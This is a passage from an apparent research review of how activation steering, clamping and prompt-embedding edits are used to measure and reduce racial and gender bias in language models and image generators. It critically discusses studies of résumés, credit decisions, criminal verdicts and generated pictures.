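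A search over 500 dimensions can fit details of its training prompts, especially when every prompt follows one template. A single direction averaged over many kinds of decisions is more likely to keep what those decisions have in common. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last position, so their edit could miss race if a different prompt made the model use it at another layer or position. Clamping at every layer and position avoids that problem but is more likely to disturb other information.

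Results also depend on the model. Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B are much smaller than the models with 12 to 27 billion parameters that Karvonen and Marks edited, and may have less consistent representations of race. Larger models can also differ from one another. In the mortgage experiments of *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, pushes towards the average for Black names changed Gemma-3 12B's approvals most, while Qwen2.5-14B responded mainly to pushes towards the average for white names.

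Difference in means probably isn't always the better way to find a direction. *DSO* (2025) compares methods for reducing gender bias when models that process both images and text make hiring decisions. For a model with 3 billion parameters, adding a difference-in-means vector lowered the bias measure only from 35.2 to 33.9 per cent, while steering optimized to reduce bias lowered it to 17.6 per cent. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the measure fell from 28.0 per cent to 27.3 per cent with the difference-in-means vector and to 14.0 per cent with the optimized steering. These experiments added the vector instead of clamping, so they don't show how well clamping would have worked.

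Some evidence for transfer comes from a different kind of model, which makes predictions from tables of data. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) built race vectors from data on urinary infections in young children and on reoffending among defendants in Florida. They tested each of four vectors on both prediction tasks and measured how much the prediction changed when they changed a person's race. The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests.

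The only failure was a vector built from the Florida data and tested on the same data, so all four transfers to the other task succeeded. Anderson and colleagues suspect it failed because they had changed each defendant's recorded race but left correlated features unchanged.

This isn't strong evidence that the tasks share a representation of race. Adding the same vector to both versions of a person's record leaves the two activations the same distance apart. The predictions must have moved closer because the later layers became less sensitive to the difference, and adding a large vector unrelated to race might have the same effect. Comparing the race vectors with random vectors of the same length would help show whether the effect is specific to race.

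To find out why the two résumé studies disagree, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time in the same model. They could train the 500-dimensional subspace on the varied scenarios that Karvonen and Marks used, then test it on lists, stated race and real résumés. If it transferred, the narrow training prompts were probably the problem. If it still failed, they could apply it at every layer or reduce its size. They should measure the accuracy of swaps as well as the remaining gap, because an edit that reduces bias across settings may not act on a representation of race that those settings share.

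### Do different cues have the same effect?

The consistency test checks whether different ways of changing race have similar effects on the same decision. Gemma 2B clearly fails it. In admissions, replacing a white name with a Black one lowered the acceptance rate from 62 to 49.75 per cent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, changing it from white to Black raised the rate from 18.75 to 57 per cent. These effects average to a rise of 13 points, which does not accurately describe either of them.

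One explanation is that the model treats an explicit statement of race, but not a name alone, as a sign that it should consider diversity. Whatever the reason, race doesn't have a single effect on these decisions, so it wouldn't be surprising if a subspace trained on names didn't work properly on stated race.

The larger models do better on the two cues that Karvonen and Marks tried. The table gives the advantage for Black candidates in percentage points, averaged over the four warnings, when the prompt includes Meta's description. Negative numbers mean an advantage for white candidates.

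| Model | Names | Names, after clamping | Colleges | Colleges, after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

Before clamping, every model favored Black candidates, whether a name or a college signaled race, and the models with large gaps for names also had large gaps for colleges. The college gaps were usually smaller, which is expected if a college is weaker evidence of race than a name. These results give some support to the idea of a single race variable, but the comparison doesn't match the cues in strength and leaves out stated race, where the smaller Gemma failed.

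### Whether the college gap comes from race

Colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so Karvonen and Marks rely on the effect of clamping. Their race direction came from a dataset unrelated to these colleges, yet clamping greatly reduced the college gap in the models where that gap was largest. They consider this their strongest evidence that the models inferred race from the college, but acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations.

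The argument depends on what the direction contains. Suppose race is on the horizontal axis of a graph and prestige is on the vertical axis, with a Howard graduate at (5, 4) and a Georgetown graduate at (1, 2). The model scores candidates by prestige alone, so the Howard graduate leads by 2 points.

If the race direction is horizontal, clamping moves the two candidates to (3, 4) and (3, 2), and the gap in their scores remains. If the direction is (4, 2), because changing the names also changed prestige, clamping moves both candidates to (3, 3) and the gap disappears. An experimenter would then see the same result as Karvonen and Marks, even though the model never used race.

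Prestige is not a very convincing alternative. National rankings usually place Georgetown and Emory above Howard, so a preference for prestige should have favored the white candidates, unless the model ranks Howard higher. A more plausible alternative is something the model associates with both Black names and historically Black colleges, such as having overcome disadvantage or adding to a company's diversity.

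A weaker version of the inference still holds. Clamping along directions learned from people's race and gender shouldn't remove a preference for a college's location or academic focus, unless the directions carry that information too. So the college probably affects the decision through something that the race cues in the other dataset also convey, which could be race or something the model associates with race.

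Even this weaker conclusion depends on clamping having no other important effect. In the college experiment, clamping closed the gap but also raised Gemma-3 12B's interview rate for both groups, from about 50 to 70 per cent for candidates from the predominantly white colleges and from 58 to 68 per cent for the others. The researchers clamped gender at the same time, and didn't compare their directions with random ones.

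Changing a model's representation of race or gender doesn't automatically make its answers more equal. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that projecting out a gender direction made a recommendation system less sensitive to gender internally, but made its recommendations for men and women differ more.

A direct test would use two predominantly white colleges of clearly different prestige. If a model prefers the more prestigious one and clamping the race direction doesn't change that preference, prestige is unlikely to explain the original result. If the preference also shrinks, either the direction encodes prestige or the edit weakens the influence of colleges in general. Repeating the test with random directions, and with race clamped but not gender, would help distinguish these two explanations.

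## Steering as a test for discrimination

Karvonen and Marks edited activations to shrink gaps they had already found by changing names and colleges. Cyberey, Ji and Evans used a similar edit to look for gaps. In an ordinary audit, a researcher writes two versions of an application and compares the model's answers. With their method, the researcher writes one version that leaves out race or gender, and changes the attribute inside the model.

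They have two main complaints about ordinary audits. Nobody can list every word that hints at gender, so an audit that changes only a few may miss a bias that other words would trigger. The results also depend heavily on which words the researcher changes.

### The slope

Cyberey and colleagues start at the neutral point and move each activation to eleven positions along the steering vector, from λ = −1 (masculine or white) to λ = 1 (feminine or Black) in steps of 0.2. They fit a straight line to the model's outputs and use its slope to measure bias.

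Suppose a model calls an applicant a bad credit risk 40 per cent of the time at λ = −1, 43 per cent at 0 and 46 per cent at 1. With these three values,

slope = (46 − 40) / 2 = 3

The rate rises by 3 points from neutral to the feminine end, and by 6 points from the masculine end to the feminine end. An ordinary audit compares a man with a woman, so its gap is more like the 6-point rise. Cyberey and colleagues compare their slopes with the gaps from ordinary audits, but comparing the signs is safer than comparing the sizes.

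A slope can also be zero when the attribute matters. If the rates were 46, 40 and 46 per cent, any sign of gender would count against the applicant, but the slope would be zero. A vector that combines several features can hide bias too. With the vector from the printer sentences, the effects of gender and warmth on the score canceled out, so a model that used gender would still have passed the audit.

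### Four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on specialized models for law, finance and medicine. There were four tasks:

- In the court task, the only evidence is something the defendant said, in African American English or mainstream English. The model convicts or acquits, or chooses between life imprisonment and death.
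- In the credit task, the model reads one of 1,000 profiles of German bank customers and predicts whether the customer is a good or bad risk.
- The admissions task is the one Nguyen and Tan used.
- In the medical task, the model answers exam questions about patients. The researchers dropped questions where the patient's sex could affect the right answer, and measured whether accuracy changed with gender or ethnicity.

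Most models showed gaps of less than 1 point in admissions and medicine when the researchers changed the text. Steering had similarly small effects, which is reassuring because a test that found bias everywhere would be useless.

Steering doesn't always give the same result as changing the text. When the researchers changed the text, Ministral-8B slightly favored Black applicants in admissions, by 0.3 points with names alone and by 2 points when they also stated race and gender. But steering towards "Black" lowered its acceptance rate, with a slope of about −1. These effects are small, but the same conflict is larger in the court task.

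### A gap that stated gender doesn't reveal

The best evidence for the method comes from the credit task. When the researchers changed the stated gender from male to female, Llama 3.1's rate of "bad credit" predictions fell by only 0.7 points. When they left gender out and steered towards "female", the slope was −5.1. The steering result suggests that the model favors women, although an audit that only changed the stated gender would probably have cleared it.

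Steering might have pushed the model into a state that no real application would produce. To check, Cyberey and colleagues put first names into the same profiles without stating gender. They took the names from US birth records, which show what share of the babies given each name were girls.

They first had each model complete "The gender of [name] is" and measured how far the activation lay along the gender vector. This position correlated with the share of girls among people given the name, at 0.70 to 0.82 depending on the model. The vector therefore tracks information about gender that real names convey.

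All four models also predicted bad credit less often for more feminine names. When only the most masculine and most feminine names were compared, Llama 3.1 predicted bad credit 4.3 points less often for the feminine names, a much larger gap than the one from stating gender. For the finance model, stating that the applicant was a woman raised the rate of bad credit predictions by 1.1 points, but feminine names lowered it by 1.8 points. Steering shifted the predictions in the same direction as the names.

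Steering succeeded here, since the dependence it suggested also appeared with ordinary text. But the result for Llama 3.1 relies on names that parents give to only one sex. If the researchers include every name that is at least 90 per cent male or female, the gap shrinks to −1.3 points. The single-sex names may also differ from other names in popularity or ethnic origin, which could account for part of the larger gap.

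### Effects on other information

An audit would be misleading if steering disrupted how the model used the rest of the application. Cyberey and colleagues checked this with the first-order Sobol' index, which measures how much of the variation in the output one input explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here y is the model's output and xᵢ is one input, such as credit history. The numerator is how much the average output, taken over all the other inputs, varies with credit history. For Llama 3.1, credit history had an index of 0.33, so it explained about a third of the variation in the model's output.

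In the credit task, steering changed the indices of the five most important inputs by at most 0.01, while stating gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. By this measure, steering changed how the model used the application less than adding names did.

The test can detect damage to the model's use of credit history, but it can't detect a stereotype that the gender vector adds equally to everyone. It therefore doesn't fully support Cyberey and colleagues' conclusion that steering isolates gender from information relevant to the task. Suppose the vector also makes every applicant seem more careful with money, and this lowers everyone's predicted risk by 5 points. The averages for good and bad credit histories both fall by 5 points, so neither their variation nor the index changes.

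### The court results

The court task comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which tested older models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, with prompts that never mentioned race. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants whose statements were in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those whose statements were in standard English.

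Cyberey and colleagues ran the task in four ways. In two, they either changed the dialect of the statement or stated the speaker's race with phrases like "a black man". In the other two, they steered with the race vectors described earlier, one built from dialect and the other from people writing as members of different races. The table shows the effect on convictions in percentage points, where positive numbers mean more convictions for Black speakers. The steering columns give slopes, so they cover only the distance from neutral to "Black".

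| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B (legal) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Stating that the speaker was Black reduced convictions in every model, and steering towards "Black" increased them in every model.

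Cyberey and colleagues emphasize that their two vectors always show the same direction of effect in this task, while the two changes to the text sometimes show different directions. This favors steering, but the size of the effect can still depend on the vector. For the legal model, one vector gives a slope more than four times the other's. The vectors came from different layers and had different scales, so an auditor with only one of them could easily have misjudged how serious the problem was.

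The race vectors are also less similar to each other than the gender vectors are. The cosine similarity between the two race vectors ranged from 0.58 for the legal model to 0.84 for Llama 3.1. In the credit task, two gender vectors from different sources had similarities between 0.86 and 0.97. Even a high similarity between the race vectors could reflect shared stereotypes as well as race. People who write as a member of another race are likely to use stereotypes, and the model may associate African American English with similar ones.

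### What the two Llama numbers measure

The figure of −14.4 is the difference for Llama 3.1 between texts that identify the speaker as Black and texts that identify the speaker as white. It includes every effect of those words on the model, such as any tendency to be more careful when someone mentions race.

The +3.2 figure comes from texts that don't state race. It is the rise in the conviction rate, in points, when the activation moves from the neutral point to the "Black" end of the dialect vector. If the effect is linear, moving from the "white" end to the "Black" end would raise the rate by about 6.4 points.

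Both numbers can be correct. Suppose stating "Black" instead of "white" moves the activation along the whole length of the vector. That movement would add about 6 points, so the words' other effects would have to subtract about 21 for a net fall of 14. A researcher could test this by stating that the speaker is Black while holding the activation at the neutral point. If the explanation is right, convictions should fall further. If they don't, the words probably affect the verdict without moving the activation much along the vector, and the vector may not represent what the model attributes to a person described as Black.

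### Why stating race might lower convictions

Other studies have found that models respond differently to stated and implied race. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 about African Americans, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious", but for speakers of African American English they included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and found that training with human feedback made stereotypes about African Americans more positive when the group was named, but had no clear effect on stereotypes about speakers of the dialect.

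The split persists in newer models, where names and dialect can have opposite effects. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. They also rated writers as less hireable when they used African American English, by an average of 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for names because auditors check them often.

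In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) suggest how this could happen inside a model. They asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with other words, such as "revolver" and "wallet". These prompts don't make clear whether "black" is a race or a color, and the models trained as assistants tended to treat it as a color. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the answer biased against Black people 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected from random pairing.

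The researchers then took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and put them into the ambiguous prompts. The share of biased answers fell to 71.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues think representing race activates the model's safety training, which suppresses the stereotype.

This intervention made race more prominent inside the model, as steering towards "Black" is supposed to do, but it made the answers less biased. The two vectors in the court task may therefore contain the stereotypes without the signal that triggers the model's caution.

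The layer where the researcher adds the vector could also matter. In the word-pairing experiment, replacing activations after layer 18 of 32 had little or no effect. A race vector added at a late layer might come too late to trigger caution but still influence the verdict. Adding the same vector at several layers would test this. If early steering lowered convictions and late steering raised them, the conflict would be due more to the choice of layer than to what the vector contains.

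### Race or the stereotype

Even if the vector raises convictions, the increase may not come from race. If the whole vector adds 3 points, attributed race might account for all 3, or it might lower convictions by 2 points while an association with crime raises them by 5. The audit gives the same result in both cases.

Dialect makes this problem worse, because it conveys social standing as well as race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tries to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the usual American comparison. Both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality and race, but the standard variety has much more prestige.

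One study measured which adjectives ten models associated with tenants, neighbors and roommates who used different varieties of English. Every model associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English for tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal, so prestige and identity both seem to matter. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and only two native speakers checked them, so the exact pattern may not hold for sentences that Nigerians write themselves. The result is still a good reason not to treat a vector built from African American English as a vector for race alone.

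Cyberey and colleagues would reply that a model's concept of race or gender needn't match a definition people choose in advance. They build their vectors from the model's own judgments about who is Black or white, or male or female. If the model treats a stereotype as a sign of gender, removing the stereotype would leave a concept the model doesn't use. It could also hide how the model discriminates. The credit task suggests this, because an audit that changed only the stated gender would have missed most of what names revealed.

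This argument works well when the model itself infers the stereotype from the attribute. If a model represents a defendant as Black and therefore as dangerous, it makes sense to include the assumption that he is dangerous in the measure of bias.

Steering doesn't show that the model infers criminality from race, because the steering vector may add both ideas at once. The example texts used to build the vector determine how much of each it adds, and they may contain much more of the stereotype than the model would infer about an actual defendant. The same doubt arose about Ahsan and Wallace's latent for Black patients. To check, a researcher could compare how far the model's activation moves along a separate direction for criminality when the speaker's race is stated and when the model is steered. If steering moves it three times as far, the audit overstates the stereotype's role for people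 whose race the model knows.

The gender result in the credit task is stronger than the race result in the court task. Changing names moved the credit predictions in the same direction as steering did. In the court task, neither stating race nor changing the dialect raised convictions in the three general models. Steering shows that something associated with race can raise them, but the study doesn't identify a change to the text that does. The legal model is a partial exception, since African American English raised its conviction rate by 2.9 points.

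### Starting from competence

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, reverse the design. They build a direction for competence, change only what the text states about a person's demographics, and test whether the activation moves along that direction. This way, they don't have to decide what a race vector should contain.

The vector is the difference in mean activations between expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novice ones, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". A text's expertise score is the position of its last activation along this vector.

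They then asked three models (two from the Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3) 2,000 questions that people in 20 occupations might ask. After each question they added a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman" and sometimes the person's occupation. They recorded the expertise score and the answer's reading level, assuming that a model writes more complex text for someone it takes to be an expert.

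They first checked that the vector affects the models. Pushing towards "expert" raised the reading level of the answers, and pushing towards "novice" lowered it. In the résumé task from Karvonen and Marks, pushing along the same vector raised the smaller Gemma's hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent in one direction and lowered it to 24.8 per cent in the other. Stating a relevant occupation also raised the expertise score, as it should.

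The results for race and gender are harder to interpret. In the main text, Fuentes and Mueller report that expertise scores respond to both, while reading levels mostly don't. For example, the smaller Gemma gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, and the larger one gave high scores to Black and Hispanic users. They conclude that the models have hidden biases that tests of their answers would miss. But in the caption of the chart showing these results, they report no significant differences between gender or race groups. Perhaps they meant only reading levels, but the caption covers both measures and doesn't restrict the remark.

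The same inconsistency appears in the hiring task. The main text reports that internal signals differ between demographic groups even though hiring rates don't, but the appendix reports no significant differences in either. For the smaller Gemma, the average expertise scores of the four groups of candidates, Black and white men and women, ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07.

The paper gives only weak evidence that race or gender changes these models' estimates of a person's competence. The evidence for income is stronger, because stating a low or high income also changed the reading level of the answers.

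The competence vector may combine several features too. Fuentes and Mueller built similar vectors for leadership, motivation, creativity and other qualities, and most of them pointed in similar directions to the one for expertise. A group could score higher because the model represents its members as more motivated. A higher expertise score also doesn't guarantee a more favourable decision. In Llama 3, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, although the model rejected only 21 of 444 résumés, so that comparison may not be reliable. Steering towards collaboration or adaptability also made the model hire more candidates.

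### Combining the two designs

Each design tests a different part of the path from a person's stated gender to the decision. Steering along a gender vector tests whether the decision depends on whatever the vector contains, but not whether an ordinary application would move the activation that far, or at all. The reverse design starts by changing the text, so it can show that stating someone's gender affects the model's internal estimate of competence. That effect may still be too small to change the decision, or something else may offset it.

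A researcher could use the same résumés to test the whole path from stated gender to expertise score to hiring decision. Suppose stating that a candidate is a woman lowers the expertise score by 2 units, and steering shows that each unit raises the chance of being hired by 1.5 percentage points. We would then expect her chance to fall by 3 points. The researcher could restore the expertise score to its original value while leaving "woman" in the text. If this removes a 3-point hiring gap, the model was probably treating women worse because it represented them as less competent.

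If there was no gap initially, restoring the score might create one in favor of women. That would suggest two effects had been canceling out, with the model rating women as less competent but favoring them in some other way. Neither an ordinary audit nor the expertise score alone could show this.

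## Changing race and gender in image models

Steering a language model usually produces only an answer, such as a Yes or No on whether to interview someone, so researchers need further tests to find out what else the vector changed. With an image generator, some other changes may be visible in the picture. If steering towards "female" also makes the person younger and moves her from an office to a kitchen, anyone can see it, and researchers can ask people to rate how often it happens.

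### How a generator makes a picture

Older face generators such as StyleGAN2 turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, directly into a realistic face. Adding a direction to the code changes the face.

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion start with random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step, a neural network takes the current picture x, the time t and the prompt c, and predicts a change v:

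new x = x − Δt × v(x, t, c)

A text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers, called a text embedding. In many of these models, cross-attention layers then let the patch where a face is forming use information from words in the prompt, such as "nurse". A researcher can apply a direction to the latent code, the text embedding or the output of a cross-attention layer.

### Matched faces

By 2020, researchers had used face generators to test other systems for bias, assuming that a generator can change one attribute at a time. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, objected that this requires unbiased training photographs, which are rarely available. When they shortened the hair on StyleGAN2's faces by moving them along a direction for hair length, the faces also looked more masculine.

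To find these directions, the researchers generated 5,000 faces, had people rate features such as gender, skin color, hair length and age, and fitted linear models that predict the ratings from each face's code. They then removed the part of the hair-length direction that lay along the gender direction, so that moving along the corrected direction changes the predicted hair length but not the predicted gender.

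They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, and the faces were supposed to match in every other way. Because a face can change even when its score doesn't, people rated these faces too, bringing the total to about 520,000 ratings. When raters saw a man in a face the generator was supposed to make female, the researchers used the raters' judgment.

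Some unwanted changes remained. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, and making a dark-skinned man look female tended to add earrings. Makeup and beards also differed between the male and female faces, which Balakrishnan and colleagues consider reasonable. They could adjust for beards in their analysis because raters had scored them, but not for earrings, which nobody had scored. They add that whether earrings are part of gender may depend on the culture.

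*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person, using 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces. It warns that human raters may also rely on unexpected cues, such as nearly identical hairstyles in two faces made from the same starting point.

### What ordinary photographs had suggested

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the faces they had generated to test two programs that classify people as male or female. An earlier study had tested commercial programs on portraits of members of African and Scandinavian parliaments and found the most errors for dark-skinned women. The two programs that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested showed the same pattern on a copy of that collection.

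On the matched faces, both programs still made more mistakes about women than about men, but changing skin color made no consistent difference. The programs made more mistakes about women with shorter hair. In a regression that adjusted for all the rated features, gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair had significant effects, while the effect of skin color was negligible.

The likely reason is that almost no light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits had short hair, so a program that takes short hair as a sign of a man would make more mistakes about the dark-skinned women. Adding more photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data might therefore help less than adding photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

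Whatever the experiment shows about the cause, the dark-skinned women in those portraits did get worse results. Adjusting for hair treats it as a confounder, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would question if hairstyle is part of how people perceive race. The experiment varied skin tone, which is only one part of a person's racial appearance.

Long hair didn't increase errors for men. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because the generator had also given many of the long-haired men beards, which made them easier to recognize as men and may have hidden an effect of hair length.

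### Adding one word to a prompt

With a text-to-image model, researchers can get directions from prompts without rating any faces. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, compare pairs such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a doctor". With E for the text encoder,

v = average over ten professions of [E(prompt with "female") − E(prompt without it)]

The method scales the vector v to length 1 and adds αv to the embedding of a new prompt, where α sets the strength. In FLUX, carpenters became female at a strength of about 0.75 and nurses became male at about 1.5, although neither was among the ten professions. At strengths above 3, the people no longer looked much like carpenters or nurses.

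Sambandham and Schön (2026) argue in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* that a vector made this way isolates the demographic direction from anything specific to a profession, because the two prompts are identical except for the added word. But the vector still includes whatever the word "female" adds besides gender, as the earlier derivation of bundled directions showed.

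Measurements in the first paper support this objection. The vectors for "male" and "female" pointed in partly the same direction, and the race vectors also formed correlated clusters. Sambandham and Schön suggest that the "male" and "female" vectors share a concept like "human subject".

As an invented example, suppose adding "female" or "male" to a prompt moves its embedding 2 units up because the prompt now describes a person more explicitly. "Female" also moves it 1 unit to the right, and "male" 1 unit to the left. The vectors are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2, 0), so contrasting "female" directly with "male" would remove the shared upward shift, but not any difference in hair or clothing that the encoder associates with the two words.

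The first paper also allows a rough check of whether the gender vectors change race. It measures diversity with entropy,

H = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of images in each group. With the right base for the logarithm, H is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. The table shows racial diversity before and after steering gender alone.

| Profession | FLUX, before | FLUX, after | Stable Diffusion 3.5, before | Stable Diffusion 3.5, after |
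|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Flight attendant | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Nurse | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Racial diversity rose in some cases and fell in others, but each figure comes from only 100 images. If a set contains only two races, a score of 0.08 means that about 98 of the 100 people are the same race, and 0.22 means that about 91 are, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The score can also stay the same when everyone's race changes, because 100 white nurses and 100 Asian nurses both score 0.

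Sambandham and Schön checked whether the pictures still showed the right profession by asking three models that answer questions about images, "Is the person in this image a mechanic?" When they steered gender in FLUX, the average probability of "yes" fell from 0.64 to 0.61 for mechanics and hardly changed for the other three professions. Perhaps the mechanics' clothes or tools became less typical, or perhaps the models are less likely to identify a woman as a mechanic. This score could stay the same even if the person's age or the quality of their clothes changed.

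Changing a person's race in an image can also change the setting. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures for the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Earlier methods that changed the man's race also changed his house, while the paper's method kept the house much the same. The pictures show that this can happen, but not how often, or whether the new houses tend to look more or less expensive.

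### Several people in one picture

Adding one vector to the text embedding affects everyone in the picture. If the prompt is "a group of nurses", adding a vector for "Black male" tends to turn all of them into Black men. Steering a language model at every word position had the same problem, since it affected both the applicant and Mr Okafor.

In their paper on spatially gated steering, Sambandham and Schön change each person separately. They let FLUX run for a few steps, until its attention layers distinguish the people, and use a small network to outline each person. They then assign each one a race and gender at random and calculate

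v = v₀ + λ × Σ Mᵢ × (vᵢ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the usual prediction, vᵢ is the prediction with person i's vector added to the text embedding, and Mᵢ is 1 inside that person's outline and 0 elsewhere. The strength λ is 4 in the main tests.

The table compares this method with ordinary steering, using 4,500 FLUX images from each. Diversity within a picture is 1 if its people are spread as evenly as possible over eight combinations of race and gender. Racial imbalance is 0 if the four races are equally common across all the pictures and 1 if everyone has the same race.

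| Method | Diversity within a picture | Racial imbalance overall |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.524 | 0.748 |
| One vector for the whole picture | 0.285 | 0.079 |
| A separate vector for each person | 0.794 | 0.299 |

Ordinary steering balanced the totals by making each picture more uniform. A test that counted only the totals would have rated it best.

The separate vectors also changed the background. When Sambandham and Schön raised λ from 3 to 6, the share of people generated with their assigned race rose from 64 to 77 per cent, while a score for background preservation fell from 0.914 to 0.876. In another set of images, made with λ at 4, that score was only about 0.75, even with outlines from a stronger segmentation model. The outline limits where the vectors are added, but later steps can still adjust the surroundings to fit the changed person. The background score ignores clothes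 and jewelry because they are inside the outline.

### Steering cross-attention

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) applies its vectors to the output of cross-attention layers. For gender, it compares male prompts with female ones. Nine pairs of phrases, such as "a man" and "a woman", are combined with 14 contexts, such as "on a beach" and "with kittens", to give 126 prompt pairs. For race, it compares prompts that name a race with prompts that don't, using 210 pairs for each race. Because both prompts in a gender pair mention gender, the effect of mentioning it should cancel out, but the race vectors may keep the effect of mentioning race.

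EquiSteer first checks how strongly the activations already point along the gender vectors. If the reading is high, the prompt probably states a gender, and the method does nothing. Otherwise it picks a gender at random and replaces the output h for each patch of the picture with

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h + αs

The first term removes everything that lies along the gender vectors. The second adds the vector s for the chosen gender, with α set to the typical reading for prompts that state that gender. Because this method projects out the existing gender component as well as adding a new one, the result depends less on which gender the model would otherwise have drawn.

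In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of CEO pictures showing women rose from 3 to 48 per cent, and the share of nurse pictures showing men rose from under 1 to 43 per cent. Across eight professions, the average distance from an even split between men and women fell from 40.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The method may be less reliable than it appears from these figures. In SDXL, a newer model, the average distance fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points in the main test, but only from 39.9 to 23.9 in a later check with fewer images and the same classifier.

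Gaintseva and colleagues also report that average image quality and agreement with the prompt hardly changed. These averages could easily miss a stereotype, because an image that shows a CEO as a woman in cheaper clothes can still be sharp and match the prompt.

A researcher could measure apparent class by adapting another of their tests. Readings along a vector for wealth perfectly separated 20 images for "a wealthy man" from 20 for "a man", and a vector for poverty did the same for "a poor man". The researcher could push the model along a race vector and see whether the wealth and poverty readings change. People could then rate the clothes and homes in the pictures, in case the readings miss something.

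### Who decides what race a picture shows

Gaintseva and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to count how often each race appeared in their images. They then compared its labels with those of GPT-4o and two human raters. Of the images that GPT-4o labeled white, CLIP gave the same label to only 26 per cent of those generated by SDXL and 5 per cent of those generated by SANA. It often labeled white people Latino or Asian.

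The measured effect of EquiSteer depended greatly on which model classified the images. EquiSteer reduced SDXL's racial imbalance by 35 per cent when measured with CLIP, but by 65 per cent when measured with GPT-4o. CLIP had missed many of the white people in the original images, so those images looked more balanced than they were. In a sample of 50 images before steering and 50 after, the human raters found that the share of white people fell from 68 to 16 per cent.

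The human raters agreed with each other on race only about 80 per cent of the time, compared with at least 99 per cent on gender. GPT-4o also answered "uncertain" for about a fifth of the images in the larger race comparison. The researchers dropped these images, so GPT-4o's results leave out the people whose race was hardest to classify.

Sambandham and Schön found much better scores when they tested classifiers on 1,832 faces from prompts that named a race. CLIP labeled about 95 per cent correctly, as did FairFace, the classifier they used in their experiments. Their test had no Latino category, which removes one of CLIP's common mistakes. The faces may also have been unusually easy to classify, because a generator given the prompt "a group of three Black women" may draw people who closely match its learned representation of that group. In that case, a high score shows that the classifier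 agrees with the generator, but not that it would do well on people who look less typical.

The choice of categories can determine what counts as success. FairFace often misclassified Hispanic and Middle Eastern people in generated images as Indian, so Sambandham and Schön left both groups out. Their methods aim for equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Indian people, so a set of images can get a perfect score without including anyone from the omitted groups.

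### When the prompt steers attention

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) studies SteerViT, a model that analyzes images rather than generating them. SteerViT takes an image and a phrase such as "the red car" and marks where the phrase applies. Six trained cross-attention layers connect its fixed vision model to a fixed text encoder. "Steering" here means using the phrase, rather than an added race vector, to change how the model processes the image.

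The researchers showed the model grids of four people who differed in perceived race, with each person appearing in every position across the grids. They asked it to pick out someone who couldn't be identified from the picture, such as "the criminal". In synthetic pictures, the model selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2). The difference was 4.7 points with real faces in the same kind of grid and 2.6 points in ordinary photographs of several people.

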